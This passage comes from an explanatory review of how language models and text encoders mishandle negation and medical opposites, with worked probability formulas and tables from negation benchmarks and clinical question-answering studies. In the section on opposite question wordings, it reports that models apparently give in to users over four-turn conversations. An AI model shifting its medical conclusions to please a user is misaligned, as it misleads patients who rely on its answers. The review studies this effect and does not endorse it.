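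Given no worked examples, Llama 3.1 8B chose wrongly on 46% to 54% of items, depending on the instructions and answer format, compared with 75% for random guessing. Between 71% and 74% of the model's wrong choices were local negations, which negate the wrong part of the statement. It picked the paraphrase, which keeps the original meaning, on only 1% to 7% of all items, so it rarely confused a statement with its opposite.

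The model made the most errors on sentences that join two claims, choosing the local negation about half the time. These items are also the most debatable. The exact negation of "He has a fever and a cough" is "He has no fever or he has no cough." The local negation, "He has a fever and no cough", also makes the original false, but it is a stronger claim than the exact negation. It is a contrary of the original, as hypokalemia is of hyperkalemia. Choosing it is a logical mistake, but a different one from ignoring the word "no".

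Giving Llama five worked examples reduced its error rate to 33–37%. Fine-tuning it on 3,772 sentences and their negations brought the rate to 21–36%, though in one set-up the fine-tuned model did slightly worse than the original model with five examples. So and colleagues also found that larger models generally scored higher.

### How a better-informed model can score worse

In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation for why larger models had sometimes done worse. They built NeQA, a set of 1,718 negated questions with two answer choices each, and treated each question as two tasks. The model has to answer the original question and apply the negation by switching to the other answer.

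Let p be the chance that the model picks the right answer to the original question, and q the chance that it applies the negation. There are two ways to get the negated question right. The model can have the original answer right and switch, which has probability pq if the two jobs are independent. Or it can have the original answer wrong and fail to switch, so that the two mistakes cancel out, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Adding these gives

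accuracy = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Suppose a model applies the negation 30% of the time, so q = 0.3. If it gets 60% of the original questions right, its accuracy on the negated ones is 0.18 + 0.28 = 0.46. If training on more facts raises its accuracy on the originals to 90%, its accuracy on the negated ones falls to 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34, because it usually repeats its original answer, which is now more often wrong for the negated question. With q = 0.8, the same improvement on the original questions raises accuracy on the negated ones from 0.56 to 0.74.

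The turning point is q = 0.5, which is easier to see if the formula is rearranged as

accuracy = 0.5 + 2(p − 0.5)(q − 0.5).

More knowledge lowers the score when q is below 0.5 and raises it when q is above 0.5. If knowledge grows steadily with model size while q stays low and then climbs sharply, the score falls and then recovers. For example, a small model with p = 0.55 and q = 0.1 would score 0.46, a medium one with p = 0.75 and q = 0.2 would score 0.35, and a large one with p = 0.9 and q = 0.6 would score 0.58. Researchers call a steady fall inverse scaling and a fall followed by a recovery U-shaped scaling.

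Zhang and colleagues found both shapes across the four sizes of GPT-3. With a plain question, scores fell as the models got larger (0.54, 0.54, 0.36 and 0.33). With a hint in the prompt, scores fell and then rose (0.55, 0.47, 0.35 and 0.51). The researchers also measured the two jobs separately for a series of OpenAI models with further training. The last column below applies the formula to the scores on original and negated questions.

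| Model | Original questions | Negated questions | Telling the two apart | Implied q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Davinci v2 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Davinci v3 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.73 |

The smaller Curie scored 0.51 on the original questions and 0.48 on the negated ones, so the fall to 0.31 for Davinci fits the explanation well. The recovery is harder to attribute to size, because the last two models in it are newer versions of Davinci. Better training probably explains more of the recovery, consistent with what Truong and colleagues found for InstructGPT.

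The table also suggests that a model can notice a negation without acting on it. Davinci v3 could tell an original question from its negated version 99% of the time, but its score implies that it switched its answer only about 73% of the time. If noticing the negation were enough, the formula would predict a score of 0.93 on the negated questions, but the actual score was 0.71. Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis explains the shape of the curves and isn't meant to predict exact scores. In clinical use, a model could therefore label "denies chest pain" correctly and still answer a question as though the patient had chest pain.

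The experiments used only 100 questions, drawn from 944 whose original versions larger models answered better than smaller ones. The team selected questions this way to make the effect easier to see, so the curves probably overstate how common the effect is. The results also depended heavily on the prompt. Davinci scored 0.09 when the worked examples in the prompt gave only answers, and 0.89 when they included reasoning steps.

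A small training experiment gives more direct evidence on the cause. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes on film reviews, varying only the share of added sentences that contained a negation. With 0.01% negated, larger models did worse on negated questions. With 0.1%, accuracy fell and then rose as models got larger, and with 1% it rose throughout. Training longer on the same data had a similar effect. So at least in this artificial setting, the point at which size starts to help depends on how many negations the model has seen.

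### What larger models did in later tests

In tests of newer text models, larger models mostly handle negation better. For *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem*, Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025) gave nine models a passage and a statement and asked whether the statement was true. They then negated the statement's main verb and asked again. One set of passages came from Wikipedia and the other from image captions. The two versions of a statement should always get opposite answers, and the table shows how often they did in English.

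| Model family (billions of parameters) | Wikipedia passages | Image captions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (3, 8, 70) | 74%, 89%, 95% | 81%, 87%, 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 7, 72) | 65%, 90%, 93% | 62%, 77%, 81% |
| Mistral (12, 22, 123) | 88%, 91%, 91% | 87%, 67%, 81% |

This measure is close to a direct estimate of q. It records only whether the answer switched, so a model that got both versions wrong would still get credit. On the Wikipedia passages, the switching rate rose with model size in all three families and leveled off at about 90%. On the captions, the relationship was weaker, and the mid-sized Mistral model did much worse than the smallest one.

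Vrabcová and colleagues think the difference comes from how much the text states explicitly. The English Wikipedia passages average 54 words and state the relevant facts, while the captions average 14 words and rely more on common sense. A clinical note that says "denies chest pain" is explicit like the Wikipedia passages, but one that leaves the reader to infer what an X-ray was negative for is closer to the captions.

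The models did worst in Czech, one of the three languages into which the team translated the sentences. The largest Llama gave opposite answers to 81% of the Czech caption pairs, compared with 92% in English. The team used machine translation and checked only a sample, so translation errors may account for part of the gap.

These results look much better than those of Kim and colleagues, even for models of about the same size. Llama 3 8B switched its answer on 87% to 89% of the English pairs here, while in Kim and colleagues' test Llama 3.1 8B repeated 39% to 71% of its correct answers when the question was negated. The first task negates a statement, and the second negates a question. Judging whether "He did not set fire to his guitar" is true seems to be easier than answering "Who did not set fire to his guitar?", a question people rarely ask.

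Larger models also did better on the harder task. Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the rate of identical answers fell with size in all four formats. With a choice of four answers, it fell from 68% of all questions for the smallest model to 31% for the largest, which is still a higher failure rate than random guessing would produce.

The pattern is less clear for vision-language models. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on 7,379 negated questions about images, such as "Who did not write this book?" with a photo of the cover. On average, the models' accuracy was 29.7 percentage points lower than on the original questions. People scored 89% on a sample of 100 questions, and most of their errors came from gaps in specialist knowledge. The best model in the results table, Molmo 72B, scored 74.5%.

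Each question had two answers, so the formula applies here as well. The last column again shows the q that the two scores imply.

| Model | Original questions | Negated questions | Implied q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo 1B | 80.7% | 32.2% | 0.21 |
| Molmo 7B-O | 81.3% | 38.6% | 0.32 |
| Molmo 72B | 87.5% | 74.5% | 0.83 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 85.4% | 53.4% | 0.55 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 88.8% | 57.2% | 0.59 |
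| Qwen2-VL 72B | 92.2% | 72.7% | 0.77 |
| Cambrian 8B | 83.8% | 55.7% | 0.58 |
| Cambrian 13B | 83.6% | 50.3% | 0.50 |
| Cambrian 34B | 87.4% | 59.9% | 0.63 |

Molmo and Qwen2-VL improve with size, mainly because they apply the negation more often. Cambrian's score dips at the middle size, 13B, because by the formula that model applied the negation less often than the 8B model. *NegVQA* presents the dip as an example of U-shaped scaling and attributes it to the medium-sized model being able to answer more questions while still not applying the negation. However, Cambrian 13B did no better than Cambrian 8B on the original questions, so extra knowledge can't have lowered its score.

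Something other than size must affect the scores, because Molmo 7B-D, a second Molmo model with 7 billion parameters, scored 55.3% on the negated questions, nearly 17 points more than Molmo 7B-O. Models of different sizes in the same family can also differ in their training or in the language model inside them, and either difference could produce a dip like Cambrian's. The formula doesn't fit InstructBLIP 7B, which got 55.3% of the original questions right and so should have scored 44.7% on the negated ones even if it never applied a negation. It scored 28.9%, so its two kinds of error were not independent or it often failed to give a usable answer.

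### Models from 2026

Hasan and colleagues, who published in July 2026, tested the newest models with detailed results. They asked 29 models whether one statement about probability followed from another, using both affirmative and negated questions. They turned step-by-step reasoning off, or to its lowest setting, where possible. Their main score is the lower of a model's accuracy on questions where the right answer is "yes" and its accuracy on those where it is "no". A model that always answers "yes" therefore scores zero, while random guessing scores 0.5.

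Only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.5. Gemma 4 31B scored highest, at 0.675, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.570. Larger models mostly did better. Gemma 4 rose from 0.233 at its smallest size to 0.675 at its largest, and Qwen 3 rose from 0.095 to 0.594, with a small dip in between.

These scores probably understate what the best models can do. In one item, the premise is that Savir might be at a party, and the question is "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The answer key lists "yes" as correct. But "might" leaves open whether his attendance is probable, so there is good reason not to call the claim false. Opus 4.7 scored only 0.248 on negated questions about inferences that don't hold, compared with 0.76 to 0.89 on the other three kinds of question. The main score also includes questions with the ambiguous wording "Does it not follow that...?"

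The questions "Is it valid to conclude...?" and "Is it invalid to conclude...?" avoid both problems. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy on these questions rounds to 100% without any reasoning steps. Sonnet 4.6 scored 88% and Opus 4.7 scored 84%. The clearer wording did not help OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-oss models, which did worse on these questions than on those using "true" and "false".

Westhelle and Moreira also found that many recent open models, including small ones, handle negation well in Portuguese. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, as in the study by Vrabcová and colleagues. Models still have more trouble with questions that ask them to produce an answer. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), models changed their answers under negation only 28.9% to 62.6% of the time.

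Reasoning before answering seems to help, but the evidence comes from older models. Kim and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 7B with a version trained to reason at length. The reasoning version gave identical answers on 17% of questions, down from 47%, and its accuracy on the original questions was 86%, down from 89%. Prompting models to reason step by step had a smaller and less reliable effect. It lowered the average rate of identical answers by 5 to 12 points in all four models they prompted, but raised ChatGPT's rate on yes-or-no questions from 31% to 35%.

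There appear to be no published negation-probe results for any model identified as released in the second half of 2026, with or without reasoning.

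## Clinical questions whose correct answer is no

The correct answer to a clinical question can be "no" even when the question contains no negative word, as in "Does dry needling add anything to physical therapy for chronic neck pain?" To answer correctly, a model has to use negative evidence, evidence that a treatment doesn't work or that a disease is absent. Most negation probes don't test this, because they put the negation into the question or the statement.

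### "No" and "no evidence"

In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, Wang and Chen (2026) used GPT-4o to write about 21,000 questions and answers from systematic reviews and clinical guidelines. About half came from narrative guidelines, which US insurers and professional societies publish as ordinary prose. The possible answers were "yes", "no" (the treatment has been shown not to help) and "no evidence" (the studies don't settle the matter).

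GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model, answered 56.3% of the narrative questions correctly, but only 31.6% of those whose correct answer was "no". It answered "yes" to the dry needling question, although according to the guideline the treatment "provides no added benefit". Wang and Chen attribute such errors to a bias toward "yes" when a text contains double negatives or other complex negative phrases.

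The study's set-up doesn't support that explanation. The model was given only the question, not the guideline, so it had no negative phrase to misread. The article also reports enough error counts to work out how many answers of each kind the model gave.

| Correct answer | Questions | Model answered yes | Model answered no | Model answered "no evidence" | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
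| Yes | 8,690 | 5,233 | 534 | 2,923 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| No | 1,450 | 241 | 458 | 751 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| No evidence | 316 | 117 | 6 | 193 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.09 |

The model made the polarity error, answering "yes", on only 17% of the questions whose correct answer was "no". It answered "no evidence" to more than half of them. It gave that answer to 37% of all the questions, although it was the correct answer to only 3%. A program that always answered "yes" would have scored 83%. Some of the questions made little sense without the guideline. One was whether "an intervention" was acceptable due to minimal harm, to which "no evidence" seems a fair reply.

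The model favored "yes" when it gave a definite answer. Excluding its "no evidence" replies, it was right on 91% of the questions whose correct answer was "yes" and 66% of those whose correct answer was "no". The tendency was stronger on 8,530 questions from Cochrane systematic reviews, which pool the trials of a treatment. There it answered "yes" to 45% of the "no" questions, but "no" to only 14% of the "yes" questions.

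GPT-5 correctly answered 65% of the "no" questions from Cochrane reviews, compared with 40% for GPT-4o-mini, but it scored slightly lower on the "yes" questions, at 75% compared with 78%. Wang and Chen still found polarity errors in GPT-5's explanations. These included sometimes reading a positive numerical result as negative because of a phrase such as "no significant".

Missing knowledge probably explains many of these errors. GPT-5 was right on 59% of questions from the least-cited reviews and 79% of those from the most-cited ones, a gap that general trouble with negation wouldn't predict. When Wang and Chen added the abstract of the right review to the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 60.3% to 91.6%. They don't report accuracy separately for the "no" questions, which make up about 27% of the Cochrane set. If the retested questions had the same mix, the model got at least 69% of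 the "no" questions right, even if all its remaining errors were on "no" questions.

The answer key also doesn't reliably distinguish "no" from "no evidence". For fluoxetine in seasonal depression, the key labels a nonsignificant result "no". For two ways of fixing a shoulder implant, it labels nonsignificant differences "no evidence", so GPT-5's "no" was marked wrong. Human reviewers accepted 85% of the generated items they checked, and they disagreed mainly because one of them distinguished "no" from "no evidence" differently.

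Wang and Chen repeated the narrative test with two later models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. They report how often the two models gave the same answer (66.8%) instead of how often each was right. At least one model must be wrong whenever the two disagree, so their average accuracy was at most 83.4%, about what the always-"yes" program would score. The agreement rate can't show whether either model did better than GPT-4o-mini on the "no" questions.

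GPT-4o-mini's best result was 94%, on recommendations from the American Heart Association. The question was whether evidence supported each recommendation, and all 158 errors were on items where the answer was "yes", so the result is weak evidence of how well the model handles questions whose answer is "no".

### The same trials and an opposite question

A model that has the relevant trials in its prompt should reach the same conclusion however a patient words the question. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *This Treatment Works, Right?* with 6,614 pairs of questions and eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each pair had a positive and a negative wording, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?", or "Is X safe for Y?" and "Is X dangerous for Y?" Both prompts contained the same trial abstracts from a Cochrane review, about five on average.

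The conclusion about the treatment should stay the same here because the evidence is the same, though the word "yes" or "no" may change. In a negation probe, by contrast, the answer should change. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled each reply by whether it described the medical outcome as higher, lower, the same or uncertain with the treatment. Two replies agreed if they got the same label.

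Replies to opposite wordings agreed 72.0% of the time. When the team gave each model the positive question twice, the replies agreed only 76.2% of the time, because models choose their words partly at random and can reach different conclusions from the same prompt. Opposite wording therefore added 4.2 percentage points to the 23.8% disagreement that occurred without any change of wording. That baseline accounts for about 85% of the disagreement between opposite wordings, and a study that didn't measure it would have made the effect of wording look nearly seven times as large.

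Yun and colleagues express the effect through odds, meaning the chance of agreement divided by the chance of disagreement:

- opposite wordings: 0.720 / 0.280 = 2.57
- same wording twice: 0.762 / 0.238 = 3.20
- odds ratio: 2.57 / 3.20 = 0.80

This matches their regression coefficient of −0.219, since e^−0.219 is also about 0.80. So the odds of agreement were about 20% lower with opposite wordings, which is easy to misread as a 20-point fall in agreement.

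The effect is small, but it is probably real because agreement fell in all eight models. But the reported significance is overstated, because the regression treats every pair as independent even though the main set of pairs came from only 368 reviews.

Another limitation is that the team repeated only the positive questions to set the baseline. If replies to negative questions naturally vary more, the extra variation would be mistaken for an effect of framing. Asking each negative question twice would show whether their replies do vary more.

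Gemini's labels are another weak point, because it scored 66.7% on a related, harder test and nobody systematically checked its labels by hand. Random mistakes would lower agreement in both conditions and tend to hide part of the effect. But a reply that opens with "No" to "Does X not work?" is ambiguous, and if Gemini misread such replies, agreement would fall only for the opposite wordings. The labels also count "higher" against "uncertain" as a disagreement, so the extra 4.2 points aren't all reversals.

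The disagreements between replies would have been hard to spot by comparing their texts. Embedding similarity was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower for opposite wordings than for repeats of the same wording, and the overlap in cited trials barely changed. Plain language made no clear difference to the framing effect.

Longer conversations had a larger effect. In these, the user first asks how effective or ineffective a treatment is, then mentions a friend's good or bad experience with it. The user then asks the model to confirm that the treatment is safe or dangerous, and finally thanks it for recommending or discouraging the treatment, regardless of what it advised.

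| Questions | Agreement, same wording twice | Agreement, opposite wordings | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% | 0.85 |
| Four-turn conversations | 78.4% | 70.7% | 0.67 |

The gap grew from 3.0 points to 7.7. Part of the increase comes from the baseline, perhaps because two equally enthusiastic users push a model the same way. The gap widened as the conversation went on for most models, but not for GPT-5.1. This looks more like models giving in to the user than misreading "not", and the two problems would need different remedies.

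### Findings that count against a diagnosis

Models can use a negative test result when asked to revise a probability. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, an early comparison on five simple cases, a language model's estimates after a negative result were more accurate than clinicians' in all five. It did less well after positive results.

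Real patients have many findings, some for a diagnosis and some against it. *SUP-MIMIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used intensive care records to test whether models can weigh them. Thirteen models received a patient's measurements from the first 24 hours, such as blood tests and vital signs, and had to say whether the patient had a particular disease. The prompts contained no clinical notes, so a model couldn't fail by misreading "denies" or "no".

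The most useful part of the test pairs two patients with similar measurements, only one of whom has the disease. A model gets credit only if it is right about both. The table compares four of the models with two simple strategies. The first two columns cover all the tests in the study.

| Model | Right when disease present | Right when disease absent | Right about both similar patients |
|---|---|---|---|
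| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% | 37% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B (medical) | 49% | 79% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35% | 75% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36% | 80% | 20% |
| Tossing a coin | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always answering no | 0% | 100% | 0% |

All thirteen models tended to answer "no disease", the opposite of GPT-4o-mini's tendency on treatment questions. Models therefore don't seem to have a general bias toward "yes" in medicine. Because of this tendency toward "no disease", a correct "no" is weak evidence that a model used the findings. Five of the thirteen did worse than random guessing on the paired score.

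GPT-4o's main fault was failing to tell the two patients in a pair apart, which is closer to negation insensitivity than to reversal. It was right about 67.7% of the individual patients and about both patients in 36.6% of pairs. Giving both patients the same answer gets exactly one of them right, so if S is the share of pairs where it did that, 0.677 = 0.366 + S/2, and S is about 0.62. It swapped the two patients' answers in the remaining 1% or so of pairs. By the same calculation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped them in about 17% of pairs.

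These sums need caution because some of the published scores are inconsistent. In a second set of pairs, both patients had the disease but looked different. Mistral 7B was reportedly right about 15.6% of the individual patients but right about both patients in 28.0% of pairs, which is impossible unless the team counted patients and pairs differently.

Yu and colleagues also describe a substantial drop in performance from their basic test to the paired ones. But every model scored higher on the individual patients in the similar pairs than on the basic test. GPT-4o, for example, scored 68% on those patients and 48% on the basic test. The 48% is close to the 50% it scored on patients who had the disease, so the basic test may consist mostly of such patients. If so, a model that tends to answer "no" would do badly on it for that reason alone.

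A model can give a wrong answer here even when its reasoning is sound. One patient was in shock, with a very low sodium and an initial potassium of 1.0. Failing adrenal glands typically raise potassium, so Qwen2.5 14B counted the low value as strong evidence against an adrenal disorder and answered "no". The answer was marked wrong because the hospital's diagnosis codes listed an adrenal disorder. Three physicians judged the measurements sufficient for diagnosis in sampled cases, but Yu and colleagues report only how well the physicians agreed with one another, not how often they matched the codes. It is therefore unclear what score on the pairs would count as good.

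### Why labeling scores are higher

A prompted GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.89 for labeling findings as absent in the i2b2 notes, and GPT-5.3 Chat reached 0.97 on a simpler radiology task. On questions whose answer was "no", GPT-4o-mini's F1 was 0.37 for narrative guidelines and 0.44 for Cochrane reviews, and GPT-5's was 0.61 for the reviews. The two kinds of test differ in too many other ways to conclude from these scores that models can read a negation but can't reason from it.

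The share of negative items explains little of the difference in scores. About 21% of the i2b2 findings are absent, while the answer is "no" for 14% of the narrative questions and 27% of the Cochrane questions. Precision tends to be lower for rarer categories, but if the narrative share rose to 21% and the error rates stayed the same, F1 would rise only from 0.37 to 0.41. The share matters more for medical exam questions. *Counting Clues* (2025) found so few negated findings in the diagnosis questions of MedQA, a licensing-exam benchmark, that a simple program did about as well when it ignored negation. A high exam score is therefore poor evidence that a model can handle negative findings.

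The scoring affects how the result looks more than the result itself. If "no" and "no evidence" counted as one answer, GPT-4o-mini would get 80% of those narrative questions right instead of 37%. But it also gave one of these answers to 40% of the "yes" questions, so its F1 for the merged category would be only 0.42.

GPT-4o-mini is smaller than GPT-4o, which probably explains some of the gap. Size can't explain all of it, because GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4o and still scored well below 0.89. Even newer models may do better. In *Not What You Meant* (2026), a test of logic problems, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every item correctly once the prompt specified which meaning of "not" to use.

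The best-supported explanation for the difference in results is whether the prompt includes the relevant text. In assertion detection the model always has the note, while in Wang and Chen's main test it had only the question. With the right abstract added, GPT-4o-mini reached 91.6% overall accuracy, about the same as GPT-4o's weighted average of 0.90 on i2b2.

Wording may matter too, since clinical notes mostly use short, direct negations. In *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026), the model Jev checked claims against reports and got all 22 direct negations right. It failed on "There is no evidence to suggest the absence of a left pleural effusion", judging that a report describing the effusion contradicted the claim.

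The remaining difference is the task itself. Labeling "denies chest pain" requires finding a negation cue and its scope, while answering a question also requires knowing what the absence implies. A model could recognize the negation and still answer incorrectly. On general questions, Davinci v3 recognized negations almost perfectly but often didn't switch its answer. In the diagnostic system that Singh described, a separate matching program turned the denied symptoms into evidence for a disease, so it isn't a clinical example of a model failing this way.

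The closest existing experiment, in *Possible or Definite?* (2026), tested whether models could label levels of uncertainty in 1,200 clinical documents and preserve them when rewriting. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled the levels with moderate accuracy. When three models summarized or revised the documents with a basic prompt, each preserved the original level less than half the time, and they turned roughly two in five of the statements they retained into definite claims. It is therefore plausible that models can also recognize a negation but fail to preserve it, though rewriting a statement is a different task from reasoning from it.

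No published study appears to have asked the same model to label negated findings and then answer questions that depend on them. The Centor score, a checklist for strep throat, would suit such an experiment because one of its four points is for the absence of a cough. The other three are for fever, pus on the tonsils and swollen neck glands. A patient with all three scores 4 if recorded as "denies cough" and 3 if recorded as "reports cough".

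The researcher would ask the model whether the cough is present or absent in each note, what each patient's score is, and, without reference to a patient, which findings earn a point. The main result would be how often the model gets both scores right when it has labeled both notes and stated the rule correctly. Identical scores would suggest negation insensitivity, and swapped scores would suggest reversal. The researcher would need to ask each question in a separate conversation so that the model couldn't use its label for the cough to work out the score.

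## Opposite conditions: why hypo- and hyper- end up close together

A model could handle every "no" and "denies" correctly and still confuse hypokalemia with hyperkalemia, because neither word contains a negation. The two conditions need opposite treatments, but doctors write about them in much the same way. Both words appear near potassium tests, kidney disease and abnormal heart rhythms. Both also appear near insulin and loop diuretics, which treat hyperkalemia and can cause hypokalemia. Either word fits in a sentence such as "Her labs showed severe ___".

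Language models learn what words mean largely from the words around them. This approach relies on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. It works well for synonyms, but opposites also occur in similar contexts. Hypokalemia and hyperkalemia can reasonably have similar embeddings because both are potassium disorders, but that similarity becomes a problem when a program uses it to measure agreement.

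### A word-count example

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two lists of numbers a and b, it is

cosine = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a · b multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. The simplest way to turn a sentence into such a list is to count how often each word occurs in it. Here are three sentences of eight different words each.

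| Sentence | Words shared with the first | Cosine with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Her blood tests this morning showed severe hypokalemia | 8 | 8/8 = 1.00 |
| Her blood tests this morning showed severe hyperkalemia | 7 | 7/8 = 0.88 |
| This morning she had dangerously low serum potassium | 2 | 2/8 = 0.25 |

Each list contains eight ones, so |a| and |b| are both √8 and their product is 8. The top of the fraction is the number of shared words. By this measure, the sentence with the opposite meaning is far closer to the first sentence than the true paraphrase is.

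In word counts, "hypokalemia" and "hyperkalemia" are unrelated. Embeddings learned from context work better for the paraphrase because they can place "low potassium" near "hypokalemia", but they also place the two opposites close together. Suppose the embeddings of "hypokalemia" and "hyperkalemia" have a similarity of s, and all other pairs of different words have a similarity of zero. Averaging the word embeddings in each sentence then gives the first two sentences a cosine of (7 + s)/8, which is 0.975 if s is 0.8.

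Inserting "no" before "severe hypokalemia" gives a nine-word sentence that shares eight words with the original, so their cosine is 8/(√8 × √9), or 0.94. If s exceeds about 0.54, replacing "hypokalemia" with "hyperkalemia" lowers the cosine less than adding "no" does.

### What biomedical encoders do with opposites

*Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (Blagec, Xu and colleagues, 2019) measured this effect with six embedding methods, now old, trained on 1.7 million biomedical articles. The best method's similarity scores for 100 sentence pairs correlated well with experts' ratings (0.82). But its average cosine was only 0.65 for the 11 pairs the experts rated most alike, compared with 0.93 for 13 negated pairs and 0.97 for 7 pairs containing opposites. All six methods scored both kinds of contradictory pair higher than the similar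 pairs, and none scored opposites lower than negations.

The samples are tiny, and the comparison isn't quite fair. The team made the contradictory pairs by hand from benchmark sentences, so those pairs probably shared most of their wording, while the similar pairs expressed one idea in different words. The result shows that the methods followed wording more than direction. A stricter test would also swap in a synonym, such as "marked" for "severe", and check whether the opposite moved the embedding further than the synonym did.

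Three years later, *No means 'No'* (Tiwary, Madhubalan and Gautam, 2022) compared affirmed and negated sentences in BioBERT, PubMedBERT and BioELECTRA, three encoders trained on biomedical text. One pair stated that a substance "had an effect" or "had no effect" on the half-life of certain molecules. The cosines were all about 0.99. The article doesn't give the number of pairs. It also gives no cosine for unrelated sentences, so these encoders might give high values to almost any pair. A cosine of 0.99 leaves an angle of about 8 degrees between the two lists of numbers, and a program trained to detect that difference might still do so reliably.

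More recently, researchers have tried to build encoders that handle negation correctly. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025), by the same four researchers who ran the ibuprofen test on GPT-3, starts from MPNet, a strong general-purpose encoder. MPNet gave "Global warming is real" a similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax", but only 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real."

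GPT-3.5 rewrote about 31,000 sentences, each in four negated and two hedged versions. One negated version used an opposite, so a "flying" plane became "grounded". Training then moved the negated versions away from the original sentence and the hedged ones, which used words such as "probably", closer to it. After training, the "hoax" sentence scored 0.39 and the "no doubt" sentence 0.85.

The new encoder also did better on NevIR, a search benchmark where each item has two queries and two documents that differ in a negation. An encoder gets credit only if it matches both queries to the right documents, so random guessing scores 25%. MPNet scored 8%, because an encoder that ignores the negation ranks the same document first both times and gets no credit. The retrained encoder scored 41%. On a set of altered biomedical statements, the correlation between its similarity scores and the intended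 ones rose from 0.16 to 0.47. But retraining also lowered the encoder's average score on ordinary search tasks from 43 to 36.

Neither test provides much evidence about opposites. The biomedical set contains statements altered by adding negations, hedges or phrases such as "there is no evidence". When Petcu and colleagues sorted 225 NevIR items by type, 177 depended on words like "not", negative prefixes and suffixes, or verbs such as "refuse". Another 31 seemed to contain no negation. The remaining types, which include pairs of opposites, accounted for only 17 items in total.

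### Searching for evidence that disagrees

Similar embeddings matter most in search. A doctor checking whether a drug lowers potassium needs to see the studies that found otherwise, but a similarity search returns studies on the same topic whatever they found. In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) built a system for a 2025 contest that required both supporting and contradicting studies. They developed it on 188 scientific claims, 64 of which had contradicting evidence, and a collection of 5,183 abstracts.

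They compared embeddings with BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. In some versions, a filter then kept only sentences containing one of 23 negation patterns from the 2001 program NegEx. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct result, so a method scores 1 if the first correct study is always ranked first and 0.5 if it is always ranked second.

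| Search method | Negation filter | Supporting studies | Contradicting studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | No | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| BM25 and embeddings | No | 0.859 | 0.385 |
| Embeddings, 25 rewordings of each query | No | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Embeddings | Yes | 0.786 | 0.766 |
| BM25 | Yes | 0.810 | 0.750 |

The paper's abstract attributes the score of 0.023 to embeddings that can't tell a negated statement from an affirmed one. The rest of the table suggests that the missing filter was the cause instead. Embeddings did slightly better than BM25 on contradicting studies when a filter was used. Without a filter, BM25 also did badly, and adding embeddings improved the results. The paper's discussion gives another explanation, that a complicated scoring formula probably pushed good results down the list. The versions also differed in other ways, including how many documents they retrieved, so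 the table can't show exactly how much the filter mattered.

The filter can miss contradictions expressed through opposites. A study reporting that a drug raises potassium contradicts the claim that the drug lowers it, but if the abstract contains no negation, the filter would discard the sentence the doctor needs.

The system did much worse in the contest itself, where it had to search about 30 million documents. Its F1 for contradicting studies was 8.6 out of 100, second among the teams, and the best entry reached 15.7. Finding studies that disagree with a claim is largely unsolved at that scale, however the system represents text.

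### Whether generative models inherit the problem

A search encoder usually compresses each text into a single list of numbers before comparing it with other texts. If the difference between hypo- and hyper- is lost there, no later step can recover it. A generative model avoids this bottleneck because it can refer back to the word "hypokalemia" in the note each time it predicts a new word.

The evidence suggests that this helps. Truong and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the NevIR queries and documents to read together, and it scored 74% without any special training, compared with 41% for their improved encoder. Llama is many times larger, which could explain the gap on its own. But Petcu and colleagues found a similar pattern among small models. On questions they generated with GPT-4o mini, nearly all the models that read the query and document together handled negation well, including one with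 only 110 million parameters. Most models that made a separate embedding of each text did poorly, including some of the same size. ColBERT, which keeps an embedding for every token instead of one for the whole text, also did well. (The test questions were imperfect, since human annotators got only about 66% of a sample right.)

Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked inside three small generative models, GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. A classifier using Qwen's internal numbers separated negated from affirmed sentences perfectly on wordings it hadn't seen in training, scoring 1.00 where guessing gives 0.5. The score fell to 0.85 after a sparse autoencoder, a tool for making a model's internal numbers easier to interpret, had re-expressed them. The autoencoder therefore lost part of the distinction that Qwen had kept.

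These results make it risky to predict a generative model's errors from embedding similarities, because two sentences can have nearly identical embeddings and still be easy to tell apart. But Balogh measured what Qwen's internal numbers contain, and a model may not use all of that information when it answers, just as Davinci v3 often failed to act on negations it could detect.

### Negation by prefix and by "not"

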